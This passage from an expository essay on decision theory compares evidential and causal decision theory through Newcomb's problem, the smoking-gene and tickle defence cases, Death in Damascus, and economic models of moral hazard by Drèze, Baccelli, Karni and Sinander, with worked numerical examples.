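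The other axiom, impartiality, concerns a test for equal probability. Suppose she ranks two incompatible propositions A and B equally, and ranks C, which is incompatible with both, differently. If she is indifferent between "A or C" and "B or C", then adding A as an alternative to C changes the value as much as adding B does, which suggests she thinks A and B equally probable. Impartiality requires the test to have the same result for every such C.

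If she satisfies these conditions, there is a probability function P and a value function V that obey Jeffrey's rule and rank every proposition as she does. But there is usually more than one such pair, even after fixing a zero and a unit for V. Put the zero of V at the value of a trivial truth, and pick a number c small enough that 1 + cV(X) is positive for every proposition X. Then

P′(X) = P(X) × (1 + cV(X)) and V′(X) = V(X) / (1 + cV(X))

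fit her preferences equally well. The reason is that P′ × V′ always equals P × V, so V′ averages correctly with the new probabilities, and V′ rises whenever V does.

Suppose the bettor gives winning a probability of 0.5 and a value of +1, and gives losing a value of -1. With c = 0.5, the same preferences fit a bettor who gives winning a probability of 0.75 and a value of only 2/3, and gives losing a value of -2. With c = -0.5, they fit a bettor who thinks she will probably lose. So the preference ranking need not even determine which of two propositions she finds more likely.

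The ambiguity disappears if her values have no upper or lower limit, because any c other than 0 would then make 1 + cV(X) negative somewhere. In 1999, James Joyce avoided that assumption by starting from two rankings, one of preference and one of comparative likelihood. Neither fix matters to an agent who already has her credences and only wants to apply the rule, since all the permitted pairs rank her acts in the same order.

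### How good must the predictor be?

Let r be the probability that Newcomb's predictor is right, whichever choice you make. Then

V(one box) = 1,000,000r

V(both boxes) = 1,000r + 1,001,000(1 - r) = 1,001,000 - 1,000,000r.

One-boxing has the higher value when 2,000,000r is greater than 1,001,000, which means when r is above 0.5005, the threshold mentioned earlier.

His accuracy need not be the same for both choices. In a general form of the problem, Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, derives a condition that amounts to this: one-boxing wins if

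P(million given one box) - P(million given both boxes) > c / (a - b),

where c is the sum in the open box and a and b are the larger and smaller amounts that the closed box may contain. With the standard payoffs the right-hand side is 0.001. Imagine a predictor who fills the box for 90.2 per cent of one-boxers and 90 per cent of two-boxers. He can hardly tell them apart, yet one box is worth $902,000 and both are worth $901,000. With $500,000 in the open box, the difference would have to exceed 0.5, and a predictor equally good at both kinds of prediction would have to be right more than 75 per cent of the time.

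### Evidence about what is already settled

The bettor's values under EDT are -20 and +2 whether her stake spurs the opponent on or a forecaster has already picked the opponent. Only the conditional probabilities enter Jeffrey's rule, and these are the same in both versions. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, use a decomposition of Gallow's to show exactly where CDT differs. They divide each state into upstream factors K, which the act does not influence, and downstream factors C, which it does. Jeffrey's rule then becomes

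V(A) = Σ P(K given A) × Σ P(C given K and A) × u(K, C, A).

Skyrms's formula for CDT, U(A), is the same except that it has P(K) in place of P(K given A). The theories therefore agree completely about how to count an act's effects. Writing v(K, A) for the inner sum, we get

V(A) - U(A) = Σ [P(K given A) - P(K)] × v(K, A).

This is zero whenever the act is no evidence about anything upstream of it. It is zero in the causal version of the betting case, because the opponent's effort is downstream of the bet and the bet is no evidence about his skill or temperament.

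In the predictive version, the opponent's strength is causally upstream of her bet, so her choice does not affect it. EDT gives the strong opponent a weight of 0.75 in the Big Bet's row and 0.25 in the Small Bet's. CDT must use the same weight in both rows, and she cannot work out that weight from these two figures alone.

Letting an act change the weight of something it cannot affect can seem strange, but Isaacs and Levinstein also describe how natural it can seem. To know how well you will do by taking one box, you need to consider only the worlds in which you take one box, and in those worlds the million is very probably there.

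Less fanciful cases have the same structure. In one that Schwarz works with, the police hold you and a partner who thinks much as you do. You will each serve five years if you both confess and one year if neither of you does. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves eight years. Suppose you care only about your own sentence and are 80 per cent confident that your partner will choose as you do. Then

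V(confess) = 0.8 × (-5) + 0.2 × 0 = -4

V(stay silent) = 0.8 × (-1) + 0.2 × (-8) = -2.4.

Under EDT you should stay silent, although confessing would shorten your sentence whatever your partner does. Schwarz's other example is a voter who is almost certain that one vote will not decide the election. She also thinks one or two per cent of her candidate's supporters will decide as she does, for the same reasons. Under CDT she should stay at home, but under EDT she should probably vote, because her voting is evidence that thousands of others will. Many people find the EDT answer more appealing here than in Newcomb's problem, though perhaps because they also think voting is a duty, which the example leaves out.

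### "Why aren't you rich?"

One-boxers often taunt two-boxers by asking, "If you're so smart, why aren't you rich?" Arif Ahmed and Huw Price turned this taunt into an argument. They argue that one-boxing has a higher average return than two-boxing and that everybody can see this in advance, so CDT commits its followers to the option that foreseeably does worse.

With a predictor who is right 95 per cent of the time, a thousand people of each kind should do roughly as follows.

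| | Million in the box | Box empty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | 950 people get $1,000,000 | 50 people get $0 | $950,000 |
| Two-boxers | 50 people get $1,001,000 | 950 people get $1,000 | $51,000 |

The last column supports the taunt. The other two support the causalist's reply that the taunt compares the wrong groups, because among people who faced the same kind of box, those who took both boxes did $1,000 better.

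Each side's comparison assumes its own rule. Sorting people by what was in the box treats the contents as fixed, as CDT does. Averaging over everyone who made the same choice weights the contents by their probability given that choice, as EDT does. Isaacs and Levinstein observe that any sensible decision theory is optimal by its own standard. They think a good objection to a theory has to make that standard look foolish, and they doubt that Newcomb's problem does this to EDT, since its followers at least end up rich.

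They are also unimpressed by earlier attempts to describe evidentialists who end up poor. In a series of bets devised by Frank Arntzenius, a predictor foresees whether the agent will win, and an evidentialist tends to lose money over time. The example relies on an odd kind of prediction and shows only a long-run tendency. In a more elaborate case by Ian Wells, the evidentialist is certain to finish poorer than the causalist, but the two have different credences about what they will do, so they are not facing the same decision.

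### Smoking and the tickle defence

The evidential comparison is less attractive when it concerns disease. In the 1950s, when the public learned that smokers get cancer much more often than other people, tobacco companies suggested that a gene causes both the desire to smoke and the cancer. Suppose you believe them. Schwarz gives the four possibilities these utilities:

| | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
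| Smoke | -9 | 1 |
| Don't smoke | -10 | 0 |

Smoking is better by 1 in both columns, and you are sure that it doesn't cause cancer. But it is a sign of the gene, so suppose that your probability of cancer is 0.8 given that you smoke and 0.2 given that you don't. Then

V(smoke) = 0.8 × (-9) + 0.2 × 1 = -7

V(don't smoke) = 0.2 × (-10) + 0.8 × 0 = -2.

By Jeffrey's rule, you should give up smoking, just as you should if smoking caused cancer. With these utilities, you should give it up whenever smoking is associated with a probability of cancer more than 0.1 higher. This is odd because giving it up would deprive you of a pleasure without changing your chance of having the gene.

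Ellery Eells replied in the early 1980s that a realistic smoker has better evidence than her own act. If the gene leads people to smoke by making them want to, she can notice whether she wants to. Suppose she does want to, and her probability of cancer given that desire is 0.8. Lighting a cigarette gives her no further evidence about the gene, so the probability is 0.8 whether or not she smokes. Smoking is then worth -7 and abstaining -8, so she should smoke according to both EDT and CDT. Philosophers call this argument the tickle defence, after the sensation that is supposed to provide the evidence.

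A convenient sensation will not always be available, so Eells relied on what he called a metatickle, a proposition T that describes the agent's own beliefs and desires. He assumed that a common cause G can affect a rational person's act A only through those beliefs and desires. It follows that

P(A given T and G) = P(A given T and not G).

Probabilistic independence is symmetrical, so P(G given T and A) = P(G given T), and once the agent knows T her act is no evidence of G. The same argument applies to Newcomb's problem, where the predictor must be responding to something in your mind that also shapes your choice. If it shapes your choice through beliefs and desires that you are aware of, your choice is no further evidence about what is in the box, and even EDT favours taking both boxes.

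Lewis accepted that the defence succeeds for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. He objected that decision theory should also guide people who can't tell exactly how strong their desires are, or whose choices have other sources. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, answers that any normative theory idealises. CDT, for example, asks people to weigh every relevant causal hypothesis, which may also be beyond them. Huttegger instead criticises Eells for never explaining how deliberation produces this self-knowledge.

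Skyrms had tried to model this, with discouraging results. In his model, the agent starts undecided and grows more confident that she will perform whichever act currently has the higher value. He assumed that the correlation between her act and the million weakens as she becomes certain what she will do. The correlation is strong at first, so she moves towards one-boxing. Once the difference between the two conditional probabilities falls to 0.001, the acts are equally good and she stops, nearly sure that she will take one box but, in Skyrms's words, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". If she had started almost certain of taking both boxes, she would have ended up taking both. Eells responded by adding an urgency to decide, but Huttegger points out that urgency is not among the beliefs and preferences that EDT starts from.

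In Huttegger's model, the correlation fades as deliberation goes on, however confident the agent is about her choice. She may lean towards one-boxing for a while, but she doesn't stop when the two acts are equally good, because she is still learning about her own attitudes. The difference between the conditional probabilities falls below 0.001, two-boxing becomes the better act, and she ends up certain she will take both boxes. This happens for a wide range of speeds and starting points.

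The argument depends on the correlation fading far enough, and Huttegger concedes that it might not. He says that a person acts with integrity if her choice depends only on her credences, her utilities and a decision rule she accepts. If she believes that the predictor knows more about how she decides than she can learn by reflection, some of the correlation may remain, and she may end up taking one box. This seems a large concession, because a predictor who has scanned your brain and is almost never wrong might know such things, and nothing in the original puzzle rules that out.

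Khan finds a different limitation by applying the model to another problem. Tereza is in Damascus and can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death has predicted where she will be tomorrow and chosen one of the two cities accordingly, and she dies if they are in the same city. Surviving is worth 10, dying is worth 0, and fleeing subtracts 1. Let x be the probability that Death will be in Aleppo given that she stays, and y the probability that he will be there given that she flees. Staying has an expected value of 10x and fleeing has an expected value of 9 - 10y, so she is indifferent when x + y = 0.9.

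In Newcomb's problem, the point of indifference depends on the difference between two probabilities, and a fading correlation must pass through it. In Tereza's case, it depends on the sum of two probabilities, x and y. Khan thinks the correlation would most plausibly fade with x and y approaching each other at the same rate. Their sum would then never change, so the outcome would depend on Tereza's starting point. If x is 0.01 and y is 0.99, their sum is 1, and she will end up certain to stay. Joyce's causal theory instead recommends fleeing with probability 0.474, using a random device if she has one. Huttegger's evidentialist will agree only if the correlation fades along a particular path and at exactly the right speed.

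The bettor whose opponent the forecaster chose also gets no guidance. If her probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 both move to 0.5, both bets are worth nothing and she is indifferent. If they settle at 0.55, the Big Bet is worth +10 and the Small Bet +1. If they settle at 0.45, the bets are worth -10 and -1. Reflecting on her own desires may convince her that her bet is no evidence about the opponent, but she still won't know which opponent she faces.

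### When it is best to do nothing

The tickle defence adds evidence to EDT until it recommends the same acts as CDT. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, argues that adding evidence cannot capture one ordinary kind of reasoning, which involves neither predictors nor hidden genes. Suppose your computer usually works but occasionally freezes, there is no repair shop nearby, and you know nothing about computers. You should leave it alone, and you can see why without estimating many probabilities, because leaving it alone will not affect how it works and tinkering will probably make it worse.

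Let E be the event that the computer works next week. Vassend thinks an evidentialist has to express these two reasons as P(E given you leave it alone) = P(E) and P(E given you tinker) < P(E). But P(E) is the average of these two conditional probabilities, weighted by how likely you are to do each act. If one equals P(E) and the other is lower, their average must be lower than P(E), which is a contradiction.

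The proof fails if you are certain that you will leave the computer alone, because tinkering then has no weight in the average and both statements can be true. But someone who is still deciding will usually give tinkering some probability, and the contradiction applies to her.

CDT avoids the problem by using two probability distributions. One describes the computer running undisturbed, and the other describes it after an intervention, which sets a variable by force and cuts it off from its usual causes. Vassend's model is a finely tuned system in which E occurs when two components, U and X, are in the same state. If U is equally likely to be in either state and X normally follows it 90 per cent of the time, E has probability 0.9 when the system is undisturbed. Forcing X into one state stops it from following U, which lowers the probability of E to 0.5. Doing nothing leaves the original distribution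 unchanged, so both of the natural reasons are true in this model.

An evidentialist can still reach the right decision by holding that leaving the computer alone raises the probability that it works (E). If it works in two weeks out of three when you leave it alone and one out of three after you tinker, and you are 10 per cent likely to tinker, then P(E) = 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/3, or about 0.63. Leaving it alone raises this to about 0.67. Vassend objects that you can no longer set P(E) equal to the observed frequency, because P(E) now depends partly on how likely you think you are to tinker.

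That drawback looks minor. You presumably left the computer alone in the past weeks, so the frequency you observed is good evidence for P(E given you leave it alone), which is the number Jeffrey's rule requires. But Vassend also argues that it matters where the conditional probabilities come from. If EDT places no limits on their source, its defenders can set P(cancer given smoking) equal to the probability of cancer after an intervention that makes the person smoke. They would then agree with CDT about smoking without appealing to a tickle, and little would remain of the dispute between the two theories.

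### Paying for better news

Lewis complained that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational". Isaacs and Levinstein think he was right but chose the wrong example, since other theories favour one-boxing for reasons that have nothing to do with good news. In their example, kidnappers holding John have tossed a fair coin that he can't see. They will release him if it landed heads and torture him if it landed tails. Before he learns the result, he goes through two rounds in which a light shows red or green. In each round, the light is red with probability 0.9 if the coin landed tails and 0.1 if it landed heads. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the device so that it shows red in any later round. After each round, the kidnappers erase his memory of it. John is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees red, and he is looking at a red light now.

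If he is someone who doesn't pay, the probability that the coin landed tails, given a red light, is 0.9. If he is someone who pays, this may be the second round and he may have rigged the light himself, which makes a red light weaker evidence of tails. For a version where the two lights differ in brightness, so that he cannot have the same experience twice, Isaacs and Levinstein calculate a probability of torture of about 0.867 given that he pays. Paying costs him at most $2, so Jeffrey's rule requires him to pay if avoiding torture is worth more than about $61 to him.

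The payment does not help John, because the coin has already landed and the kidnappers torture half of the people who pay and half of those who don't. Isaacs and Levinstein compare his case to one in which a company warns you the day before each of your migraines. For an extra fee, the company will also send false warnings at random, so that each warning is less alarming. EDT does not recommend buying the false warnings, because buying them would not change your risk of a migraine. But if you received a warning, learning that you had already bought the false ones would be good news, and John's payment is evidence that he bought something similar in the past.

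The one-boxer who pays to keep the contents of Newcomb's box secret has a better excuse than John, because she is preventing a later choice that she now regards as a mistake, and he has no later choice of this kind to prevent. The tickle defence does not help him either, because what matters is whether he actually pays in each round, and being aware of his desires does not break the link between his two choices.

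The question about riches also counts against the evidentialist in John's case. People who refuse to pay are tortured no more often than people who pay, and they keep their money. Payers do better only on an odd measure, the number of tortures per red light seen, and they improve that figure by producing extra red lights. An evidentialist who appeals to average returns in Newcomb's problem has to explain why average returns don't count here.

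The objection depends on some assumptions about memory and self-location, although the version with different brightnesses avoids the most disputed of them, and the authors suggest replacing the memory loss with a pair of twins who always choose alike. The objection is to Jeffrey's rule in its plain form, and the authors accept that adding a requirement that an act must still look best once you suppose you have decided on it would plausibly change the verdict. CDT also has awkward cases. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, holds that Newcomb cases support CDT while examples devised by Ahmed support EDT, and that getting all of them right requires a new theory.

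## Economic models in which actions change the probabilities

Economists who let probabilities depend on actions usually mean causal dependence, where EDT and CDT agree. They ask instead what an observer can learn about a person's beliefs from her bets if she can influence the events she bets on.

Economists call this situation moral hazard, a term from insurance. Suppose an insurer sets a premium using the usual frequency of house fires, then offers to pay out more than a house is worth. Some customers will take less care, and a few may set fire to their houses, so the insurer can no longer rely on the usual frequency. Baccelli (2019), in *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility*, adapts the problem to decision theory. Unlike the insurer, the observer in this version has no money at stake and only wants to know how likely an agent thinks the events are. He sees every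 bet she would take but not what she does to make a bet pay off.

The side action changes the probabilities here, not the bet. Buying fire insurance does not itself cause a fire, but it may give the owner a reason to start one.

### Drèze's archer

The economist Jacques Drèze developed the first theory of this kind in his 1958 doctoral thesis. Drèze (1987), in *Espérance morale avec risque moral*, introduces it with the example of an archer about to compete at the Olympics. The archer is indifferent between receiving $100 if he wins, if he loses or if a fair coin lands heads, which suggests that he gives himself an even chance of winning. But he may not be indifferent when the prize is $100,000, because he could aim to miss if losing paid that much.

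Drèze tests for moral hazard by letting a coin toss decide whether an archer gets a prize for winning a contest or for losing it, and asking whether the archer cares if the toss comes before or after the contest. Suppose he wins half the time when he tries and never when he misses on purpose. If he sees the toss first, he tries when the prize is for winning and misses when it is for losing, so his chance of the prize is 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1 = 3/4. If the toss comes afterwards, his chance is 1/2 whatever he does.

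Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann's "reversal of order" axiom requires the archer to be indifferent to whether the toss comes before or after he shoots, which excludes moral hazard. In Drèze's weaker version, the archer never strictly prefers the later toss, because learning early which bet he holds may help him and cannot hurt. Drèze added that the timing should not matter when the toss is between a bet and a prize that is the same in every state, because the archer can shoot as if he held the bet and loses nothing if he turns out to hold the constant prize.

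Together with more familiar axioms, these give a set P of probability distributions over the states and a utility function u such that the value of a bet f is

V(f) = max over p in P of Σ p(s) × u(f(s)).

P contains the distributions that the agent thinks she can bring about, and she values each bet assuming she will choose the best strategy for it. If she can bring about two distributions, she can also bring about any weighted average of them by choosing at random between the strategies that produce them. The formula omits the strategies because the observer never sees them.

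Drèze's formula leaves out the disutility of effort. It also assumes that the agent has the same P available whichever bet she holds, so it does not fit a nervous archer whose aim gets worse as the prize grows.

### The manager's bets

Baccelli's example is a manager who can put in a word about the promotion of a colleague's employee. If she stays out of it, his chance is 1/2. By recommending him or warning against him she can move it anywhere between 1/4 and 3/4, at no cost to herself. Assume that her utility equals the dollars she receives. Drèze's formula then gives

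V($100 if he gets the promotion) = 3/4 × 100 = 75

V($100 if he does not) = (1 - 1/4) × 100 = 75

V($50 for certain) = 50.

The manager would pay up to 75 cents per dollar of prize for either bet, so her betting rates for and against the promotion add up to 1.5. For someone with a single probability p, they would add up to p + (1 - p) = 1. Hers add up to more than 1 because she would make a different recommendation under each bet. This doesn't make her easy to exploit, because once she has paid $75 for one bet, she will pay only $25 for the other, since the two together are worth exactly $100.

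Averaging the two bets state by state gives $50 whether or not he gets the promotion. Under ordinary expected utility, an average of two equally good bets is as good as either of them. For the manager, the average is worse by 25, because she gains nothing by using her influence when the payoff is the same in both states.

Of Savage's axioms, P2, the sure-thing principle, is the one that typically fails. It allows the manager to ignore any state where two bets pay the same when she chooses between them. To show the failure, Baccelli adds a second employee, who works at a firm where the manager knows nobody. This employee's chance of promotion stays at 1/2 whatever the manager does.

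| | Both get promotions | Only the second does | Only the first does | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet f | 50 | 0 | 40 | 30 |
| Bet g | 0 | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| Bet f′ | 50 | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| Bet g′ | 0 | 50 | 10 | 100 |

Bets f and g differ only in the two left-hand columns, and there f′ and g′ are the same as f and g. According to P2, she should therefore prefer f to g exactly when she prefers f′ to g′. If she raises the first employee's chance to 3/4, f is worth 37.5 and g is worth 25. If she lowers it to 1/4, f is worth 22.5 and g is worth 35. The most she can get is 37.5 from f and 35 from g, so she prefers f. But the same calculation gives 45 for f′ and 57.5 for g′, both by lowering his chance, so she prefers g′. The right-hand columns matter because the $100 for "neither" gives her a strong reason to argue against the first employee, and g′ is worth more than f′ when she does.

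P4, the axiom about the size of prizes, still holds. The manager raises the chance of promotion to 3/4 whether the prize is $1 or $1 million, so a larger prize never changes which of two events she would rather bet on. Baccelli notes that this may surprise people who think moral hazard makes probabilities depend on payoffs. In this model, the probabilities depend on which outcome pays more, but not on how much more.

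P3 requires roughly that if an agent prefers $50 to $0, she also prefers $50 to $0 as the payoff on any event she takes seriously. This fails only if she can reduce an event's probability to zero. Suppose she has complete control over whether her employee is promoted, and a bet pays her $100 if he isn't. She will block the promotion, so she doesn't care whether the bet pays $50 or $0 if he is promoted.

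Conditional expected utility theory also assumes complete control: the agent can choose which event will occur. R. Duncan Luce and David Krantz published the theory in 1971, and Peter Fishburn gave different axioms for it in 1973. In *Moral Hazard and Conditional Preferences* (1995), Drèze and Rustichini show that it can be seen as a special case of decision theory with moral hazard.

### An optimist would bet the same way

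Baccelli argues that, when there is moral hazard, an observer can keep Savage's framework and replace his model of choice. In the framework, an observer records choices among functions from states to payoffs. Savage's model of those choices uses a single probability distribution. Many theorists regard moral hazard as incompatible with the framework itself. Baccelli quotes Joyce, the causal decision theorist, who wrote in 1999 that the framework makes sense only when the probabilities of the states are independent of the agent's choice.

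His argument uses a well-known theory of caution by Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler. Their max-min expected utility also uses a set of distributions, but values a bet by the worst of them:

W(f) = min over p in P of Σ p(s) × u(f(s)).

Someone who followed this rule with the manager's range of probabilities would value each $100 bet at 25 and the sure $50 at 50, so her betting rates would add up to 0.5. Gilboa and Schmeidler intended the rule for people who cannot settle on one probability, as when they bet on the urn of unknown composition in Ellsberg's puzzle.

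Because the maximum of a quantity is minus the minimum of its negative, the manager prefers f to g exactly when a cautious person with the utility function -u prefers g to f. Reversing the preferences therefore turns any axioms for the cautious rule into axioms for the manager. Alon and Schmeidler axiomatised the cautious rule in Savage's framework in 2014, without assuming any probabilities in advance. Their axiom of uncertainty aversion implies that averaging two equally good bets never makes the agent worse off. Baccelli replaces it with an axiom under which averaging never makes the agent better off, and keeps the other axioms.

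So Savage's framework can accommodate at least one form of moral hazard. However, an observer cannot tell from the manager's bets alone that she has any influence. A person with no influence, who considers every probability from 1/4 to 3/4 possible and always assumes the most favourable one, would make the same bets. The result also does not answer Joyce if his point is about advice, because the manager has to know which probabilities she can bring about before she can use the formula, and Baccelli claims compatibility only for describing choices.

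### When effort costs something

Effort is usually unpleasant or expensive, and when it is, the size of the stake matters. Suppose the bettor has a 0.5 chance of winning her match (event W) and can raise it to 0.6 by training hard, which lowers her utility by 5 units. The opponent no longer reacts to the stake.

| | No effort | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Big Bet | 0.5 × 100 - 0.5 × 100 = 0 | 0.6 × 100 - 0.4 × 100 - 5 = 15 |
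| Small Bet | 0.5 × 10 - 0.5 × 10 = 0 | 0.6 × 10 - 0.4 × 10 - 5 = -3 |

For a stake of x, training adds 0.2x to the expected payoff, so it is worthwhile when x is above 25. That makes it worthwhile on the Big Bet but not on the Small Bet, so P(W) is 0.6 if she bets big and 0.5 if she bets small. She should bet big and train.

P4 now fails. Suppose she can instead bet the same stakes on drawing a red ball from an urn in which 55 of the 100 balls are red. At a stake of 10 she prefers the urn, which is worth 1, to the match, which is worth 0. At a stake of 100 she prefers the match, which is worth 15, to the urn, which is worth 10. An observer who ignored effort would again infer conflicting beliefs from her choices at the two stakes. Baccelli gives a similar example in which the manager controls a promotion, but securing it costs her up to 20. She bets on that promotion rather than on a stranger's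 when the payoffs are 100 and 0, but not when they are 50 and 40. An observer can therefore sometimes distinguish costly influence from optimism, which he can't do when influence is free.

The economist Edi Karni builds these costs into his theory. Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, replaces states with "effects", which determine what a bet pays but whose probabilities the agent's action may change. She chooses an action a and a bet b together, after seeing an observation x such as a medical test result. The value of the pair is

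U(a, b) = Σ π(θ given x, a) × u(b(θ), θ) + v(a),

where θ is an effect, π is its probability given the observation and the action, and v(a) is the direct utility of the action. In the bettor's case, v is -5 for effort and 0 for no effort, and the formula gives the four values in the table.

One of Karni's examples is a woman who takes a genetic test for a mutation that increases her risk of breast and ovarian cancer. The test result is the observation, the action is whether to have preventive surgery, the effects are her later states of health, and the bet is her insurance. Surgery changes her chance of cancer but not her chance of carrying the mutation. Accordingly, each observation in Karni's theory has the same probability for every action.

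Adding v(a) as a separate term works if the action does not affect how the bettor values money. If she trained by paying a coach, she would have less wealth and might be more cautious about the bet. *Bayesian decision theory with action-dependent probabilities and risk attitudes* (Karni 2013) extends the theory to such cases.

Karni assumes that the observer can see actions as well as bets. In the table he would see how the bettor ranks all four cells, whereas an observer who sees only bets learns just the best value in each row. Sinander (2023), in *Optimism, Overconfidence, and Moral Hazard*, deals with effort that is both costly and hidden. In his model, the agent in effect chooses the probability distribution itself and pays a cost c(p) for it:

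V(f) = max over p of [Σ p(s) × u(f(s)) - c(p)].

Drèze's formula is the special case in which c is zero for every distribution in P and infinite for all others. Sinander shows that six testable axioms characterise the model. Under one of them, the agent again dislikes averages of equally good bets, because fitting one level of effort to a mixture is harder than fitting a separate level to each bet. His proof also uses a mirror image, here of a theory in which a hostile Nature chooses the probabilities and incurs a penalty for its choice.

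If utility is unbounded, choices among bets determine both the utility function u and the cost function c. The cost of a distribution p is the largest amount, across all bets, by which a bet's expected utility under p exceeds the value the agent places on it. At P(W) = 0.6, the bettor's stake of x has an expected payoff of 0.2x, but she values it at 0 up to a stake of 25 and at 0.2x - 5 beyond that. The difference rises to 5 and stays there, so an observer can work out that training costs her 5 without ever seeing her train. The observer cannot tell whether she trains for one exhausting hour or ten easy ones, because her bets depend only on the least costly way to reach each probability.

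All of this concerns the influence she believes she has. Sinander distinguishes two ways she can be wrong about it, using the cost function c(p) = α(p - β)², where p is the chance of success. She expects a chance of β without effort, so an optimist has a high β. Someone confident of her influence has a low α. With α = 500 and β = 0.5, the bettor would choose a probability of 0.52 for the Small Bet and 0.7 for the Big Bet. If she were more confident, with α = 250 and the same β, she would choose 0.54 and 0.9.

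### Beliefs when the value of money depends on the state

Savage's method of reading beliefs from bets also assumes that a prize is worth the same in every state. But winning at the Olympics might turn Drèze's archer from a contented gym teacher into a rich manufacturer of sports equipment, and change how much another $100,000 is worth to him. If he prefers to bet on winning, he may think he is likely to win, or he may just have more use for the money if he does.

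Bets alone cannot separate these explanations, because expected utility multiplies probability by utility. For any other distribution q that gives every state a positive probability,

p(s) × u(x) = q(s) × [p(s) / q(s)] × u(x).

An agent with probabilities p and utility u makes the same bets as one with probabilities q whose utility in state s is u multiplied by p(s)/q(s). If p is 1/2 for each of two states, q could be 1/4 and 3/4, with utility doubled in the first state and multiplied by 2/3 in the second. Karni points out that Savage obtains a unique probability only by adopting the convention that a constant prize has the same utility in every state, which the agent's choices do not establish.

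Drèze and Karni both thought that moral hazard could solve this problem, and the manager's case shows why. Suppose an observer tries to divide her probabilities of promotion and no promotion by two factors, k and m, and to multiply her utilities by the same factors. The new probabilities must add up to 1 when she recommends the employee and also when she warns against him:

(3/4)/k + (1/4)/m = 1 and (1/4)/k + (3/4)/m = 1.

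The only solution is k = m = 1, so no rescaling is possible. Drèze proved that the same holds whenever P contains as many linearly independent distributions as there are states.

Baccelli shows that Drèze and Rustichini were wrong in 2004 to equate this condition with the agent's believing that she can influence the probability of every state. Suppose there are three states, and the agent can choose any distribution of the form (p, 1 - 2p, p). She can influence every state, but the first and last always have equal probability. If her utility is u in every state, her bets would be the same if the distributions were (p/2, 1 - 2p, 3p/2) and her utilities in the three states were 2u, u and 2u/3. The observer therefore cannot tell whether she thinks the last state is as likely as the first or three times as likely. Drèze's mathematical condition is still correct, but it is more demanding than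 his verbal description of it.

Baccelli also doubts that these are the probabilities the observer wanted. Even if the manager's bets show that her probabilities range from 1/4 to 3/4, each one is her belief about the promotion given one way of using her influence. She would assign 1/2 if she stayed out, but that probability does not affect her bets. If it were 0.7, she would still value both $100 bets at 75. An observer who wants to know the employee's prospects therefore learns mainly how much the manager can influence the promotion.

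Karni's richer data avoid part of the difficulty. The observer looks for constant-utility bets, such as insurance that would leave the woman in his example equally well off sick or healthy, instead of assuming that a fixed sum has the same utility everywhere. If she held such a policy, she would judge surgery only by its direct burden, and the observer could see from her choices that the test result did not change how she ranked her actions. Karni's probabilities are then unique if the actions make enough difference to the effects. They still depend on the action, but this matters less to an observer who can see which action she takes. Baccelli's objection is strongest when her actions are hidden, as economists usually assume they are.

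### Influence without prediction

These models cover causal dependence when it works through something the agent does besides betting. They do not directly cover the bettor whose opponent sees her stake and tries harder. Like the nervous archer, she has different probabilities available for different bets. In Drèze's and Sinander's models, the same probabilities are available whatever the agent bets on, and in Karni's, the probabilities depend on her action but not on her bet. The bettor can still use the redescribed states that list how the match would go under each bet.

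Predictive dependence does not fit Drèze's model at all. Suppose his set P contains 0.05 and 0.95 as the possible probabilities that Newcomb's second box holds the million. His formula evaluates each bet at the most favourable probability, so taking both boxes is worth 0.95 × 1,001,000 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 951,000, and taking one is worth 950,000. But nobody can expect to average $951,000 by taking both, because the 0.95 applies to people who take one. It is wrong to treat 0.05 and 0.95 as probabilities you could bring about, because you cannot influence the contents. P should therefore contain a single distribution, and the model offers no way to find it.

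If the two figures are entered in Karni's formula as the probabilities given each act, it favours one-boxing, as Jeffrey's rule does. However, Karni interprets the dependence of π on the action as the agent's belief about her ability to influence the effects, and in Newcomb's problem she has no such ability. His theory allows for facts settled beforehand only if she observes them before acting, which excludes a hidden prediction. These economists did not set out to say whether an act's evidence about such a prediction should count, and none of them provides a probability of winning for the bettor whose opponent a forecaster picked last night.

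## When the choice changes the reasons for it

The forecaster picked the bettor's opponent last night, but to apply CDT she still needs a single probability of winning. Her best evidence about that opponent is what she is likely to do. That evidence changes as she makes up her mind, and this can change which bet looks better.

### A bettor who talks herself out of both bets

Let b be her credence that she will take the Big Bet. Her probability of winning (event W) is 0.4 given the Big Bet and 0.6 given the Small Bet, so overall it is

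P(W) = 0.4b + 0.6(1 - b) = 0.6 - 0.2b.

A bet of size x is worth x(2P(W) - 1), which gives

U(Big Bet) = 20 - 40b and U(Small Bet) = 2 - 4b.

If she is sure that she will bet small, the Big Bet is worth +20 and the Small Bet only +2, so she has reason to switch. But as she becomes more inclined to bet big, b rises, and above 0.5 both bets have negative values and the Small Bet loses less. Once she is sure that she will bet big, the Big Bet is worth -20 and the Small Bet -2, so she has reason to switch back.

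The classic example is Gibbard and Harper's Death in Damascus, the problem that Khan adapted for Tereza. Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, again gives survival a value of 10 and death a value of 0, but subtracts nothing for either journey. If Death's prediction is always right, the utility of going to Aleppo is 10 times your credence that you will go to Damascus, and the utility of going to Damascus is 10 times your credence that you will go to Aleppo. You should therefore go to whichever city you think you are less likely to choose.

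Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden (2016) call decisions like this self-frustrating, and they contrast them with self-reinforcing ones. We can turn the bettor's case into a self-reinforcing one by changing the forecaster's habits. Suppose that he picks the weak opponent when he expects the Big Bet and the strong one when he expects the Small Bet, so that P(W) is 0.6 given the Big Bet and 0.4 given the Small Bet. Then P(W) = 0.4 + 0.2b, and

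U(Big Bet) = 40b - 20 and U(Small Bet) = 4b - 2.

Now the Big Bet is better above b = 0.5 and the Small Bet is better below it.

| | Values if she is sure to bet big | Values if she is sure to bet small |
|---|---|---|
| Original forecaster | Big -20, Small -2 | Big +20, Small +2 |
| Reversed forecaster | Big +20, Small +2 | Big -20, Small -2 |

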